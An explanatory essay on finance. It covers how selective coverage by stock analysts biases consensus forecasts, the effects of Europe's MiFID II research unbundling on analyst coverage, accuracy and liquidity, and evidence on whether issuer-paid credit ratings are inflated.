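Selective coverage can make published forecasts optimistic even when every analyst reports honestly. If analysts who like a company publish on it and those who dislike it stay silent, the consensus forecast averages only the favourable views. Nobody can measure the effect directly, because the missing opinions leave no record. But the companies that analysts ignore or drop tend to do worse than the ones they cover, which suggests the effect is real and fairly common.

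McNichols and O'Brien (1997) proposed in *Self-selection and analyst coverage* that published forecasts look optimistic because analysts with unfavorable views stay silent, whereas the usual explanation is that analysts inflate their forecasts. An analyst who fears losing access to managers or a banking deal can publish nothing, and so avoid telling a lie that someone could later discover.

### An honest average that is too high

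Suppose many analysts study Alder Pumps, again the invented company that will earn $2.00 a share. Their private forecasts follow a bell curve centred on $2.00 with a standard deviation of 10 cents. Analysts who expect less than $1.95 say nothing, and the rest publish their private forecasts unchanged.

Let x be the number of standard deviations by which a private forecast exceeds the truth, and let c be the cut-off below which analysts stay silent (here −0.5). The height of the bell curve at x is φ(x), and the share of forecasts below x is Φ(x), so the share of analysts who publish is 1 − Φ(c). To find the average published forecast, one adds up every x above c, weighted by φ(x), and divides by that share. The slope of the bell curve at x is −xφ(x), so the weighted sum comes to φ(c). Therefore:

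average published error = φ(c) ÷ (1 − Φ(c))

With c = −0.5, φ(c) is 0.352 and 69% of analysts publish, so the average published forecast is 0.352 ÷ 0.691, or about 0.51 standard deviations too high. Alder's consensus is therefore $2.05, even though no analyst has misreported a forecast.

| Cut-off c | Analysts who stay silent | Average error (standard deviations) | Alder's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
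| −2 | 2% | 0.06 | $2.01 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.29 | $2.03 |
| −0.5 | 31% | 0.51 | $2.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | $2.08 |
| +1 | 84% | 1.53 | $2.15 |

Using the median instead of the mean helps only a little. With the cut-off at −0.5, the median is still 0.40 standard deviations too high. The published forecasts also have a standard deviation of only 7 cents, so analysts seem to agree more than they do.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the error silence can explain. If Alder's consensus were $2.20, as it was in January in the earlier example, about 94% of analysts would have to stay silent to produce the whole error. When forecasts miss by much more than they differ from one another, as often happens before a recession, most of the error must come from something the analysts share.

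The calculation also assumes that analysts' private forecasts for a given company scatter around its actual earnings. Across many companies, the effect of silence depends on how well analysts allow for their own mistakes. If the companies they expected to earn $2.10 did earn $2.10 on average, and the same was true at every other level, the remaining forecasts would still be right on average after the low ones were left out. Silence adds more optimism when analysts allow too little for error in their own high estimates, or when an analyst hears bad news and leaves an old forecast in place.

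The bias should be larger where analysts disagree more, since doubling the standard deviation in the example doubles the error in cents. Scherbina (2002), in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News*, tested this by sorting US shares into five groups by the spread of analysts' forecasts. From 1983 to 2000, average forecasts were most optimistic for the companies with the widest spread, and analysts later cut those forecasts the most. In Scherbina's model, these cuts happen even if no analyst misreports, because views converge as the year goes on and fewer pessimists are far enough from the rest to stay silent.

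The data do not fit the model perfectly. The lowest published forecast also fell during the year, which the model can explain only if analysts with roughly average views were staying silent too. Scherbina accepts that analysts may also have inflated their early forecasts. Companies with a wide spread of forecasts tended to be smaller and to have done badly beforehand, so some of their later disappointments may have had other causes.

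### What analysts add and what they drop

McNichols and O'Brien studied a random sample of 523 analysts, who covered 3,774 companies between July 1987 and December 1994. They compared analysts' first ratings on newly added shares, their last ratings on shares they then dropped, and their ratings on shares they continued to cover. To avoid mistaking old coverage for new, they counted a share as added only if it appeared more than six months after the analyst entered the database.

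Sun and Liu (2010) reused these data in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, which gives the breakdown below. Return on equity is a company's profit divided by its shareholders' capital, here minus the industry median. Added shares are compared with continuing shares that the analyst had rated before, and dropped shares with continuing shares that the analyst rated again later.

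| | Added | Comparison group | Dropped | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong buy" or "buy" | 68.7% | 49.2% | 39.6% | 56.8% |
| "Hold" | 28.9% | 41.2% | 49.7% | 35.3% |
| "Sell" or "strong sell" | 2.4% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 7.8% |
| Median return on equity in the next financial year to end (percentage points above industry) | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Analysts rated shares they had newly added to their coverage much more favourably than the others. Those companies also earned more, which there would be no reason to expect if analysts had rated them highly only to please managers. Scherbina reports that McNichols and O'Brien also found that analysts' earnings forecasts for added shares were less optimistic than their last forecasts for shares they later dropped. One would expect the opposite if analysts began coverage by flattering the company.

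Analysts seem to have held negative opinions that they never published about shares they stopped covering. Half of these shares had a final rating of "hold", and only about one in ten had a "sell". But the dropped "holds" later earned a median of 2.5 points above their industry, compared with 4.4 points for "holds" that analysts kept covering. Sun and Liu found no significant difference in later profitability between dropped "holds" and "sells" that analysts kept covering.

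But analysts may not have foreseen all of this. If an analyst drops a company in November and its financial year ends in December, most of that year's results are already public or easy to guess. The analyst may also have issued the final rating months earlier and believed it at the time.

Share returns differed much less than profitability did. Over six months, the median share that analysts dropped trailed companies of similar size by 1.7%, compared with 0.7% for its comparison group. The median share they added trailed by 0.8%, compared with 1.4% for its comparison group. Analysts were therefore better at choosing profitable companies than underpriced shares, presumably because prices already reflected most of what they knew.

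*The Trouble with Good News* (1997), a press release from Stanford's business school, reports that companies none of the sampled analysts covered had even lower returns on equity than the companies that analysts had dropped. It also reports that analysts took longer to deliver bad news, with a median of 127 days between downgrades and 98 days between upgrades. This delay has a similar effect to silence because the old, higher rating stays in the average for an extra month.

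Analysts can cover companies selectively without hiding anything. Lee and So (2016), in *Uncovering Expected Returns*, start from the premise that analysts have limited time and prefer to spend it on companies that will perform well. An analyst who never studies a weak company has no bad opinion of it to withhold. The published forecasts still cover a favourable selection of companies, but there may be no unpublished forecast that would correct the consensus for any one of them.

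### New companies with fewer analysts than expected

Newly public companies are a good place to look for selective coverage, because analysts have to decide whether to start covering them. In *Analysts' Selective Coverage and Subsequent Performance of Newly Public Firms*, Das, Guo and Zhang (2006) counted how many analysts published anything about each company, regardless of what they published. Because a raw count would mostly reflect size and publicity, they predicted how many analysts would forecast a company's earnings in its first six months as a public company, using its size, the number and reputation of its underwriters, its first-day price rise and several other features. They used the difference between the actual and predicted numbers to estimate analysts' unspoken opinion.

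In a 2005 draft, Das and colleagues compared actual with predicted analyst coverage for 4,082 US companies that went public between 1986 and 2000. They sorted the companies into thirds by the difference and measured returns from the 7th to the 42nd month after the offering. The third with the least coverage relative to the prediction trailed similar companies by 8.0% a year, while the third with the most beat them by 0.7%. Companies with unexpectedly high coverage were also more profitable in each of the next three years.

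Coverage might raise a share price by attracting investors. Das and colleagues argue that such attention should fade, whereas the gap in returns was wider over three years than over one. Publicity also doesn't easily explain the difference in profits, although being well known may help a company raise money and win customers. Analysts may also have chosen companies likely to need more banking services. These would often be growing companies with good prospects, so this motive is hard to separate from choosing companies they expected to do well.

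The results imply that the analysts who issued no forecast had negative information, or at least guessed well. The results can't be used to correct the consensus, because they don't show how low those analysts' forecasts would have been.

### Three traces of a missing opinion

Dropped coverage is the most obvious sign of a withheld opinion, but analysts also drop companies when they change jobs or when their employers cut research budgets, as many did after a European reform changed how investors pay for research. *Is there life after loss of analyst coverage?* examined 3,219 US companies that lost coverage between 1983 and 2004. They were more likely to be small, unprofitable and heavily indebted. Analysts may have dropped them to avoid publishing unfavorable opinions, but such companies would also bring in little trading commission. Companies that gave banks more underwriting business were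 less likely to lose coverage. Analysts may have been reluctant to drop their bank's clients, or companies that could sell new securities may have been healthier.

A fall in the share price after an analyst stops covering a company doesn't prove that the analyst had a low opinion of it either. Prices also tend to fall when a broker closes its whole research department, which has nothing to do with its analysts' opinion of any particular company. The date when coverage ended is also uncertain, since the end may become visible only months later, and *Identification of Analyst Coverage Initiations* warns of similar errors in dating the start of coverage.

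A forecast that an analyst has stopped updating can be an earlier sign of withheld news. Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, calculated the proportion of each company's analysts who had stopped revising their annual earnings forecasts. A higher proportion predicted disappointing earnings and a fall in the share price around the announcement. Institutional investors tended to sell as the proportion rose, so some of them seem to have noticed that news was being withheld.

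Analysts may be silent because they have no news and so no reason to revise a forecast. *No news is bad news?* (2015), a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found lower returns for the companies on which analysts had been silent longest, and the effect was stronger in months when analysts were issuing forecasts more often. Silence is therefore more suspicious when most analysts are updating their forecasts, but this doesn't show why any particular analyst was silent.

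Late entry instead lowers average optimism, since the pessimists do eventually publish. According to the CFA Institute's *Analyst Pessimism and Forecast Timing* (2013), analysts who issue their first forecast in the last six months before the annual results are more pessimistic than others forecasting at the same time. This explains a significant part of the fall in average optimism over the year. Suppose eight analysts forecast $2.10 for Alder in January and four more join in September with $1.90. The consensus falls from $2.10 to $2.03 without anyone changing a forecast. But the latecomers may not have had a low opinion of Alder in January, or any opinion. They may also look pessimistic only because some of the earlier forecasts are out of date.

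Analysts can have commercial reasons for staying silent that have little to do with pessimism. *Long-Horizon Forecasts* (2024) found that analysts were more likely to publish forecasts for distant years if their employers earned a larger share of their revenue from trading fees. The paper's explanation is that brokers weigh the publicity such forecasts bring against their likely inaccuracy.

### Why investors don't simply assume the worst

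In theory, silence should not mislead investors. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies that choose not to issue guidance, describes the standard argument, which goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. If investors assume that each silent company's news is average for silent companies, those with better news will disclose it. The average for the rest then falls, more of them disclose, and eventually only those with the worst news stay silent.

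The argument works less well for analysts. It requires investors to know that the silent party has information, and most analysts have never studied most companies. Analysts are also under less pressure to speak, because they don't suffer as a company does when investors assume the worst about its shares. Scherbina's results suggest that investors did not fully allow for silence, since they could have predicted some of the price falls from forecasts that analysts had visibly stopped updating.

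### Mistaking silence for something else

Comparing the published forecasts of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts can't reveal silence that affects both groups equally. If both withhold forecasts below the same cut-off, their averages will match and both will be too high. If only one group withholds its low forecasts, its published forecasts will be higher, as though its members had exaggerated. Unaffiliated analysts are freer than the lead underwriter's analyst to ignore a company they dislike, so their silence may have made affiliated analysts look less biased than they were.

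Researchers can also mistake silence for a psychological error. Ling Cen, Gilles Hilary and K. C. John Wei found that analysts seemed to keep their forecasts too close to the norm for a company's industry. Samar Ashour and Grace Qing Hao re-examined this with data on nearly 14,000 companies from 1986 to 2014, as Adkison (2020) describes in *Beat the Street*. They found that analysts withheld more bad news about companies with high credit risk, especially around credit rating downgrades. After they controlled for credit ratings and withheld news, the measure of closeness to industry norms no longer predicted forecast errors. Training analysts to avoid the psychological error would do little if the real problem is that analysts don't publish their lower forecasts.

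Penalties for false statements don't reduce selective coverage, and may increase it. Suppose five analysts privately expect Alder to earn $1.90, $1.95, $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10. Their average is $2.00. If the most pessimistic analyst publishes $2.00 to please the managers, the consensus is $2.02. If a regulator makes that too risky and the analyst publishes nothing, the consensus rises to $2.025, which leaves investors slightly worse informed than the false forecast did.

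Publishing the distribution of a firm's ratings doesn't solve this either, because it includes only the companies the firm still rates. A firm with 50 "buys", 40 "holds" and 10 "sells" can stop rating the last ten companies and report 56% "buys" and no "sells".

A more direct remedy would be for firms to commit to a list of companies and forecast dates before their analysts form opinions, since otherwise the list itself would be selective. Firms would also report every forecast they later withdraw or leave out, so readers could at least count the missing ones. Analysts could still copy the consensus for companies they disliked, so even a complete set of forecasts could include dishonest ones.

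## What happened when Europe made investors pay for research separately?

Fewer analysts covered European companies, and those who remained generally made more accurate forecasts. Researchers disagree about which companies lost coverage, whether the better or the worse analysts left, and whether published opinions became less optimistic. Britain and the EU have since let investors pay for research and trading together again, for reasons that the studies only partly support.

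### Paying for research with trades

Before 2018, European asset managers usually paid for analysts' research through their trading commissions. Suppose a manager buys €50 million of shares for a pension fund. A broker that only carries out trades would charge 0.03%, or €15,000. The manager instead chooses a broker that charges 0.10%, or €50,000, and also supplies research. The pension fund pays the extra €35,000, because trading costs come out of its assets, but it sees only the total commission. If the manager had bought the research directly, the cost would have come out of the manager's own profit.

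Analysts therefore had a reason to encourage trading, which was one source of their optimism. A working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), *MiFID II research unbundling* (Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo, 2021), describes two further problems. Managers could end up paying more for trades than they would if they saw the price of research separately. Brokers also had a reason to produce more research than investors needed, because it brought in trades.

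The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) took effect on 3 January 2018. It required brokers to charge separately for research and trading, which the industry calls unbundling. Fund managers could pay for research themselves or charge their clients through a research payment account, with a budget agreed in advance. According to *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020), managers also had to show that outside research improved their investment decisions, but not that research by their own staff did. Most chose to pay for outside research themselves, which gave them a strong reason to buy less of it. A survey cited in the paper's 2019 draft found that European fund managers cut their 2018 budgets for equity research by 20%, or $300 million.

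The US reforms of 2002 and 2003 had tried to separate research from underwriting. Unbundling instead dealt with trading revenue and hidden costs, so analysts still had a reason to favour companies whose underwriting business their banks wanted.

### How much coverage disappeared

Most studies compare the change in Europe with the change in North America over the same period:

effect of unbundling = change in Europe − change in North America

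This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected both regions equally, such as a worldwide fall in brokers' profits. It may understate the effect of Europe's rule, because some global asset managers began paying for research separately outside Europe too.

Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, compared EU companies with US ones. Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, made the same comparison but used quarterly forecasts and left out the UK, where managers could already direct part of their commissions to separate research providers. Fang and colleagues included the UK and added Canada to the comparison group. Amzallag and colleagues instead compared smaller companies with larger ones within the EU and the UK.

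| Study | Comparison | Analysts per company | Size of forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Mota | EU and US | Down 7.67% | Down 18.02% |
| Lang and colleagues, 2019 draft | Europe without the UK, and US | Down about 10% | Down for the same analysts |
| Fang and colleagues | Europe, and US and Canada | Down 6.12% | Down for the same analysts |
| Amzallag and colleagues | Smaller and larger European companies | No larger fall for smaller companies | No worsening for smaller companies relative to larger ones |

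The percentages in the table are based on very different starting numbers of analysts. In Fang and colleagues' data, the average European company had about seven analysts and lost 0.44 of an analyst. Lang and colleagues counted only analysts who published quarterly forecasts, who are rare in Europe. Their average company had 1.82 of these analysts before the change, so a 10% fall is less than 0.2 of an analyst.

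Fang and colleagues also found that 238 European companies, 7.6% of those they compared, had at least one analyst in 2017 and none in 2018. The 2019 draft put the number at 334, of which 305 had only one analyst to begin with, so losing all coverage usually meant that a single analyst had stopped forecasting. The 238 companies were smaller, younger and less profitable than the rest, and such companies tend to lose analysts in ordinary times too. But the increase in companies losing all coverage was much greater in Europe than in North America.

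Critics of the rule had feared that small companies would lose the most analyst coverage. In IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, Guo and Mota report that coverage of large companies fell by 10.74%, while coverage of small and medium-sized ones hardly changed. Lang and colleagues also found no significant fall for small companies, but they found falls of nearly 13% for large companies and 25% for medium-sized ones. But Fang and colleagues found that small companies lost more coverage than larger ones.

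Some of this disagreement comes from how "small" is defined. Fang and colleagues classed a company as small if it was small *for the number of analysts it had*, to avoid picking out companies merely because they had few analysts. Under this definition, a company with assets of €200 million and eight analysts might count as small, while one of the same size with a single analyst might not. Their result may therefore mean that analysts left companies that had unusually many analysts for their size, which would be close to Guo and Mota's view that unbundling removed surplus research.

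Amzallag and colleagues found no material evidence that smaller companies had suffered, but their method could only detect whether smaller companies fared worse than larger ones. If the rule had cut coverage of both groups by 8%, they would have found no effect. Their results are good evidence that the rule didn't hurt smaller companies more than larger ones, but they are little evidence of whether it reduced research overall.

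Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Research unbundling and market liquidity*, studied 1,132 companies on London's two share markets from 2015 to 2020. On the Main Market, where most large companies are listed, the average number of analysts per company fell from 9.1 to 8.0. On AIM, a more lightly regulated market for smaller companies, it rose by 6.3%, from only about 1.5. AIM companies must retain a nominated adviser, a firm that guides them on the market's rules, and about three-quarters use the same firm as their broker. These firms often publish research on their clients, so AIM companies may have kept their coverage partly because they were paying the firms that wrote it, which replaces one conflict of interest with another. Fu and colleagues nevertheless found that forecasts for AIM companies became significantly more accurate.

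### Better forecasts, or fewer bad forecasters?

These studies measure errors regardless of direction, so smaller errors mean greater accuracy but not necessarily less optimism.

Analysts' average accuracy can improve without any of them getting better, if the less accurate ones leave. If three analysts miss a company's earnings by 4, 6 and 11 cents, their average error is 7 cents. If the third one leaves, the average falls to 5 cents. Guo and Mota's 18% is measured by company, not by analyst, so it can include this effect as well as real improvement. They found evidence of both, since inaccurate analysts were more likely to drop out and the remaining ones became more accurate.

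Fang and colleagues studied only analysts who had covered the same company before and after January 2018. These analysts' errors fell relative to those of analysts covering North American companies. Lang and colleagues also compared analysts with their own earlier records and found the same. Together, these results are good evidence that the departure of weak analysts only partly explains the fall in errors.

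The most likely reason for the improvement is that managers had begun to choose research on its merits, and analysts had to compete for smaller budgets. Lang and colleagues also found that analysts covered fewer companies, which would leave more time for each. But Fang and colleagues found that the average number of companies per analyst rose slightly, from 13 to 14, so a lighter workload may not be the explanation.

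Studies agree less on which analysts left. In the 2019 draft by Fang and colleagues, analysts who dropped European companies had been less accurate, more optimistic and less experienced than those who kept covering them. But a 2023 version of the study by Lang and colleagues found that more accurate and senior analysts were more likely to leave and join investment firms. These findings can both be true if brokers cut their weakest analysts while investors hired some of the best. Fang and colleagues did find that European investment firms employed more analysts of their own after the change, relative to North American firms. A good analyst who makes this move keeps forecasting, but the forecasts go only to the new employer and no longer enter the public record.

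The 2019 draft also found no significant change in the error of the consensus forecast, a test that does not appear in the 2020 version. Individual analysts can improve while the consensus hardly changes, because averaging already cancels many of their separate mistakes. If s is the typical size of an error that all analysts share, u the typical size of each analyst's own error, and n the number of analysts, then:

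typical consensus error = √(s² + u² ÷ n)

Suppose eight analysts cover a company, with a shared error of 6 cents and individual errors of 10 cents. The typical error of their consensus is 7.0 cents. If one analyst leaves and the others reduce their individual errors by 18%, to 8.2 cents, the consensus error falls only to 6.8 cents. Each remaining analyst's total error falls by 13%, but the consensus error falls by only 3%, which would be difficult to detect with about a year of data. An investor who reads a single analyst's report therefore benefits much more than an investor who uses the consensus.

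### Less reward for optimism

The most direct test of the conflict is *MiFID II and the unbundling of analyst research from trading execution* (Lourie, Shanthikumar and Yoo, 2023). It examined how closely a broker's share of trading in a company was associated with the optimism, accuracy and frequency of its analyst's forecasts. All three associations weakened in Europe after the rule took effect. European analysts also became less likely than American ones to remain optimistic about the shares that mattered most to their employers. Lourie and colleagues call the rule at least partially successful.

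Analysts' reward for accuracy through trading also weakened, yet they became more accurate. This suggests that selling research directly gave them a new incentive to be accurate that more than made up for the weaker reward from trading.

Liu and Yezegel (2020), in *Was MiFID II effective in unbundling execution and research services?*, found that after MiFID II brokers gained significantly less trading when they changed a recommendation, while total trading in response to such changes stayed the same. Investors apparently still acted on the advice but felt freer to trade through another broker. Liu and Yezegel also found that forecasts became less biased.

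The evidence on recommendations is mixed. In 2019 drafts, Fang and colleagues found that the proportion of "hold" and "sell" ratings rose, while Lang and colleagues found more "buys" and "strong buys", fewer "holds" and no significant change in "sells". The two teams measured different things. Fang and colleagues counted all the current ratings on each company, so the share of "holds" and "sells" would rise if optimistic analysts left. Lang and colleagues followed the same analysts over time and looked at recommendations issued alongside quarterly forecasts. Only about 11% of European forecasts came with a recommendation after the change, so their result covers a small part of analysts' work.

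Lang and colleagues also found that analysts became more likely to lower their earnings forecasts and less likely to raise them, which makes forecasts easier for companies to beat. They suggest that analysts who had to prove their value to paying clients needed better access to managers, and so tried to please them. If so, unbundling reduced one source of bias but increased another. The evidence is circumstantial. Falling European profits could also lead analysts to cut forecasts, though they would not easily explain why the same analysts issued more "buy" recommendations.

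### Shares became harder to trade

Research can make a share more liquid, meaning investors can trade it cheaply without moving the price much. Dealers who worry that a customer knows more than they do protect themselves by widening the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Public research narrows that difference in knowledge.

Fang and colleagues found that spreads widened in Europe relative to North America. Lang and colleagues found the same, along with larger price movements when companies announced their earnings, which suggests that less of the news had reached investors beforehand. Individual forecasts had become more informative, but there were too few to make up for the lost coverage.

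MiFID II changed many other rules on the same day, including those on high-frequency trading and trade reporting, so Fang and colleagues do not attribute the fall in liquidity to unbundling alone. The London comparison helps because both markets were in the same country and subject to the same directive. Fu and colleagues found that liquidity worsened on the Main Market, where coverage fell, and improved on AIM, where it rose. Liquidity also fell when a broker stopped covering a company, although brokers may drop companies that investors have already lost interest in.

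Amzallag and colleagues found wider spreads for smaller companies relative to larger ones, but no deterioration in two measures of how much investors could trade without moving the price. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Anselmi and Petrella that found no effect on liquidity. Companies may have limited the loss of liquidity themselves. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure*, published in *Management Science*, found that European companies began to give fuller earnings guidance and that this reduced the loss.

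Wider spreads made trading more expensive for investors, but they also saved money on research they did not need. Guo and Mota did not settle whether investors benefited overall.

### Letting investors combine the payments again

The EU relaxed the rule before researchers had settled these questions. In December 2020 its member governments approved an exemption for research on companies whose market value had stayed below €1 billion for the previous three years. They wanted to help smaller companies attract research. Two months later, Amzallag and colleagues published their finding that smaller companies had not lost more coverage than larger ones.

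Britain, which had left the EU, went further and from 1 August 2024 let asset managers again make joint payments for research and trading, whatever the size of the company being researched. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, said in *Payment optionality for investment research* (2024) that it wanted to give managers more flexibility in how they buy research. According to the consultancy Ocorian (2024), the regulator was also responding to calls from the industry and hoped to make British firms more competitive internationally. In 2025, another FCA policy statement, PS25/4, extended the option to fund managers and loosened some of the conditions, according to Mondaq's *Final UK rules on options for fund managers' payment for investment research*.

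The EU followed with its Listing Act, a package of laws adopted in 2024. Directive 2024/2811, the part that amends MiFID II, removes the €1 billion limit, allowing joint payments for research on companies of any size. The directive's stated purpose is to revive investment research, especially on smaller companies. Member states had until 5 June 2026 to put it into national law.

The studies support the concern about the quantity of research more strongly than the concern about small companies. Markets Media's *MiFID II unbundling damaged research and liquidity in London's main market* reports that Ru Xie, who co-wrote the London study, said its findings supported British plans to exempt smaller companies. The findings do support an exemption for small companies on the Main Market, where liquidity deteriorated most. But the many small companies on AIM gained both coverage and liquidity while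 the rule was in force.

A stronger reason for change is a legal conflict with the United States, which would exist whether or not unbundling improved European forecasts. Under US rules, brokers who accept direct payment for research must register as investment advisers, which brings extra duties and supervision. The SEC gave temporary relief in 2017. Maleva-Otto (2024) writes in *Takeaways From New FCA Rules On Research Payments* that British managers had struggled to keep some of their American research suppliers, and that the new option would help.

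The new joint payments also differ from the old bundled commissions. The British option uses commission sharing, in which a broker sets aside part of the commission and the manager decides which research firms receive it. Managers must also set a research budget, assess the value of what they buy and tell clients about the arrangement. In the earlier example, the pension fund could again pay the €35,000, but the manager could send it to an independent firm while trading through the cheapest broker. The analyst's pay therefore doesn't have to depend on trades with the analyst's own employer. The studies of unbundling cover the years when payments were separate, so they can't show whether managers will use this freedom or go back to rewarding brokers with trades.

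## Does a credit rating change when the issuer pays for it?

Issuer payment probably raises credit ratings, though for ordinary corporate bonds the average change seems to be less than one notch. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s and issuers have mostly paid since, a shift in the opposite direction from European share research. The clearest evidence of bias comes from the years when one large agency had started charging issuers and the other had not. Economists disagree about whether the higher ratings were less accurate, and about whether competition between agencies makes ratings worse.

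### From selling books to charging borrowers

In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most of the railroad bonds listed in the US. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that public information largely explained the grades, and no regulation referred to them. Yet when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, the bond's yield rose, apparently because investors cared about the grades themselves.

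Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the economist Lawrence White's observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let subscribers copy ratings for people who had not paid. An issuer can't avoid paying by copying a rating, because the rating is about its own bond.

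The timing is only suggestive, but the free use of ratings was a real economic problem. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper by Cole and Cooley (2023), shows that charging investors works well if an agency can prevent such use, but that otherwise the agency produces too little information.

### Rules that put a price on a grade

US bank regulators had referred to ratings since the 1930s. In 1975 the SEC created a formal category of recognised agencies, whose ratings could count for regulatory purposes. Seven agencies had this status at first, but mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no new ones until 2003, according to *The Credit Ratings Game* by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010).

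Such rules make a high grade valuable even to someone who doesn't believe it. Before 2021, the capital rules for US life insurers sorted bonds into only six groups (Drexler and Polacek 2026, *Market Knows Best*). An insurer needed the same capital for an A- bond as for an AAA bond, six notches above it, but more for a BBB+ bond, one notch below it. The rules now distinguish 20 grades, so almost every notch changes how much capital an insurer needs.

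Private rules can have the same effect. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond indices used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings. A bond rated BBB- by one and BB+ by the other, on S&P's scale, therefore counted as below investment grade, or junk. Lehman then added Fitch and began using the middle of the three ratings, so a BBB- from Fitch was now enough to move that bond into the investment-grade index.

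Bernstein and colleagues point out that these rules make modern ratings hard to study, because a grade could affect demand for a bond even if it contained no information. Cole and Cooley argue that regulators' reliance on ratings has distorted them more than the issuer-pays model has. But the two can reinforce each other, since the rules make a high grade worth buying and the issuer-pays model gives issuers a way to buy one.

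### Three honest agencies and an inflated grade

Rating shopping and rating catering both inflate ratings, but only catering requires an agency to lower its standards. Suppose a bond deserves BBB. Each agency rates it BBB half the time, and BBB+ or BBB- a quarter of the time each, so each agency is right on average. The agencies' errors are independent. If the issuer asks for several ratings and publishes only the best, the published rating will be above BBB on average.

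With three agencies, the published grade is too low only if all three grades are too low, which has a probability of (1/4)³, or 1.6%. It is too high if at least one agency gives BBB+, which has a probability of 1 − (3/4)³, or 57.8%.

| Agencies asked | Published grade too high | Correct | Too low | Average inflation (notches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 50.0% | 6.2% | 0.38 |
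| 3 | 57.8% | 40.6% | 1.6% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 76.3% | 23.6% | 0.1% | 0.76 |

This is the same arithmetic as selective coverage by share analysts, except that here the issuer decides which opinions stay hidden.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) built a model of ratings shopping in which every agency reports truthfully. Their main result is that shopping inflates ratings more when assets are complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them, but they disagree more about a complex security. If each agency's errors in the example were two notches instead of one, the average inflation with three agencies would double to 1.13 notches. The issuer would also have more reason to ask additional agencies, because the potential gain is larger. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked and how much agencies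 tend to disagree, but the model assumes that they take the published grade at face value.

If one of the three agencies caters to issuers by raising all its grades by one notch, its chance of giving the single highest grade rises from 17% to 55%, and the average inflation of the published grade rises from 0.56 to 1.11 notches. Issuers who shop for ratings therefore reward agencies for catering, even if they never ask for a favour.

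The two problems need different remedies. If the issuer had to publish all three grades, their average would be correct if the agencies were honest, but it would still be a third of a notch too high if one agency inflated its grade to please the issuer.

### When a fee is worth more than a reputation

Agencies say they would lose their business if investors stopped trusting them. Bolton and colleagues worked out when this threat is strong enough to keep an agency honest. In their model, an agency examines an investment that may be good or bad and gets a mostly accurate signal of which it is. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, so the agency earns nothing from a bad one. The SEC found in 2008 that this payment arrangement was typical for structured products.

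If an agency calls an investment good despite a bad signal, and the investment defaults, investors discover the deception and ignore the agency from then on. A single agency will inflate the rating if:

fee > e × p × ρ

Here e is the probability that the signal is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of the future profits the agency would lose. Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $10 million. The expected cost of inflating is 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1.8 million. The agency will inflate the rating for a fee of $2 million but not for $1 million. If an economic boom cuts the default probability to 8%, the expected cost falls to $720,000, and the agency will inflate it even for $1 million.

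Booms can also raise the fee. Some investors in the model understand the agency's incentives, while others trust whatever rating they see. An issuer will pay more for a good rating when more investors are trusting, which Bolton and colleagues expect in a boom. Large issuers add to the risk of inflated ratings, because their bigger or repeated fees may outweigh the same loss of reputation.

The model probably overstates the effect of reputation. It assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues acknowledge is "somewhat extreme". In practice, an agency can often say that it made an honest mistake.

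Competition has two opposing effects on an agency's honesty in this model. A rival reduces the fee an agency can charge, and so the reward for inflating ratings, but it also reduces the future profits the agency would lose if caught. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, leaving only the effect of issuers shopping for ratings. If one agency reports "good" and the other "bad", the issuer can publish only the "good" report, which it could not do with a single honest agency. Two honest agencies can therefore leave investors worse off than one, although they are still better than one dishonest agency. This result requires enough trusting investors to make shopping worthwhile.

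### S&P before and after July 1974

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which allows an unusually direct test. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

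According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, which lowered a bond's yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points. This saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million.

Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a change in the economy can't easily explain why the gap closed. Moody's might have become stricter at the same time, which would also have narrowed the gap. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or that had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. We would expect this pattern if the fee influenced the rating.

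The strongest reply is that S&P's new clients may have given it better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined both agencies' switches and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones. When an issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company tended to be more profitable later. On this view, the agency had learned good things about the company that outsiders did not know.

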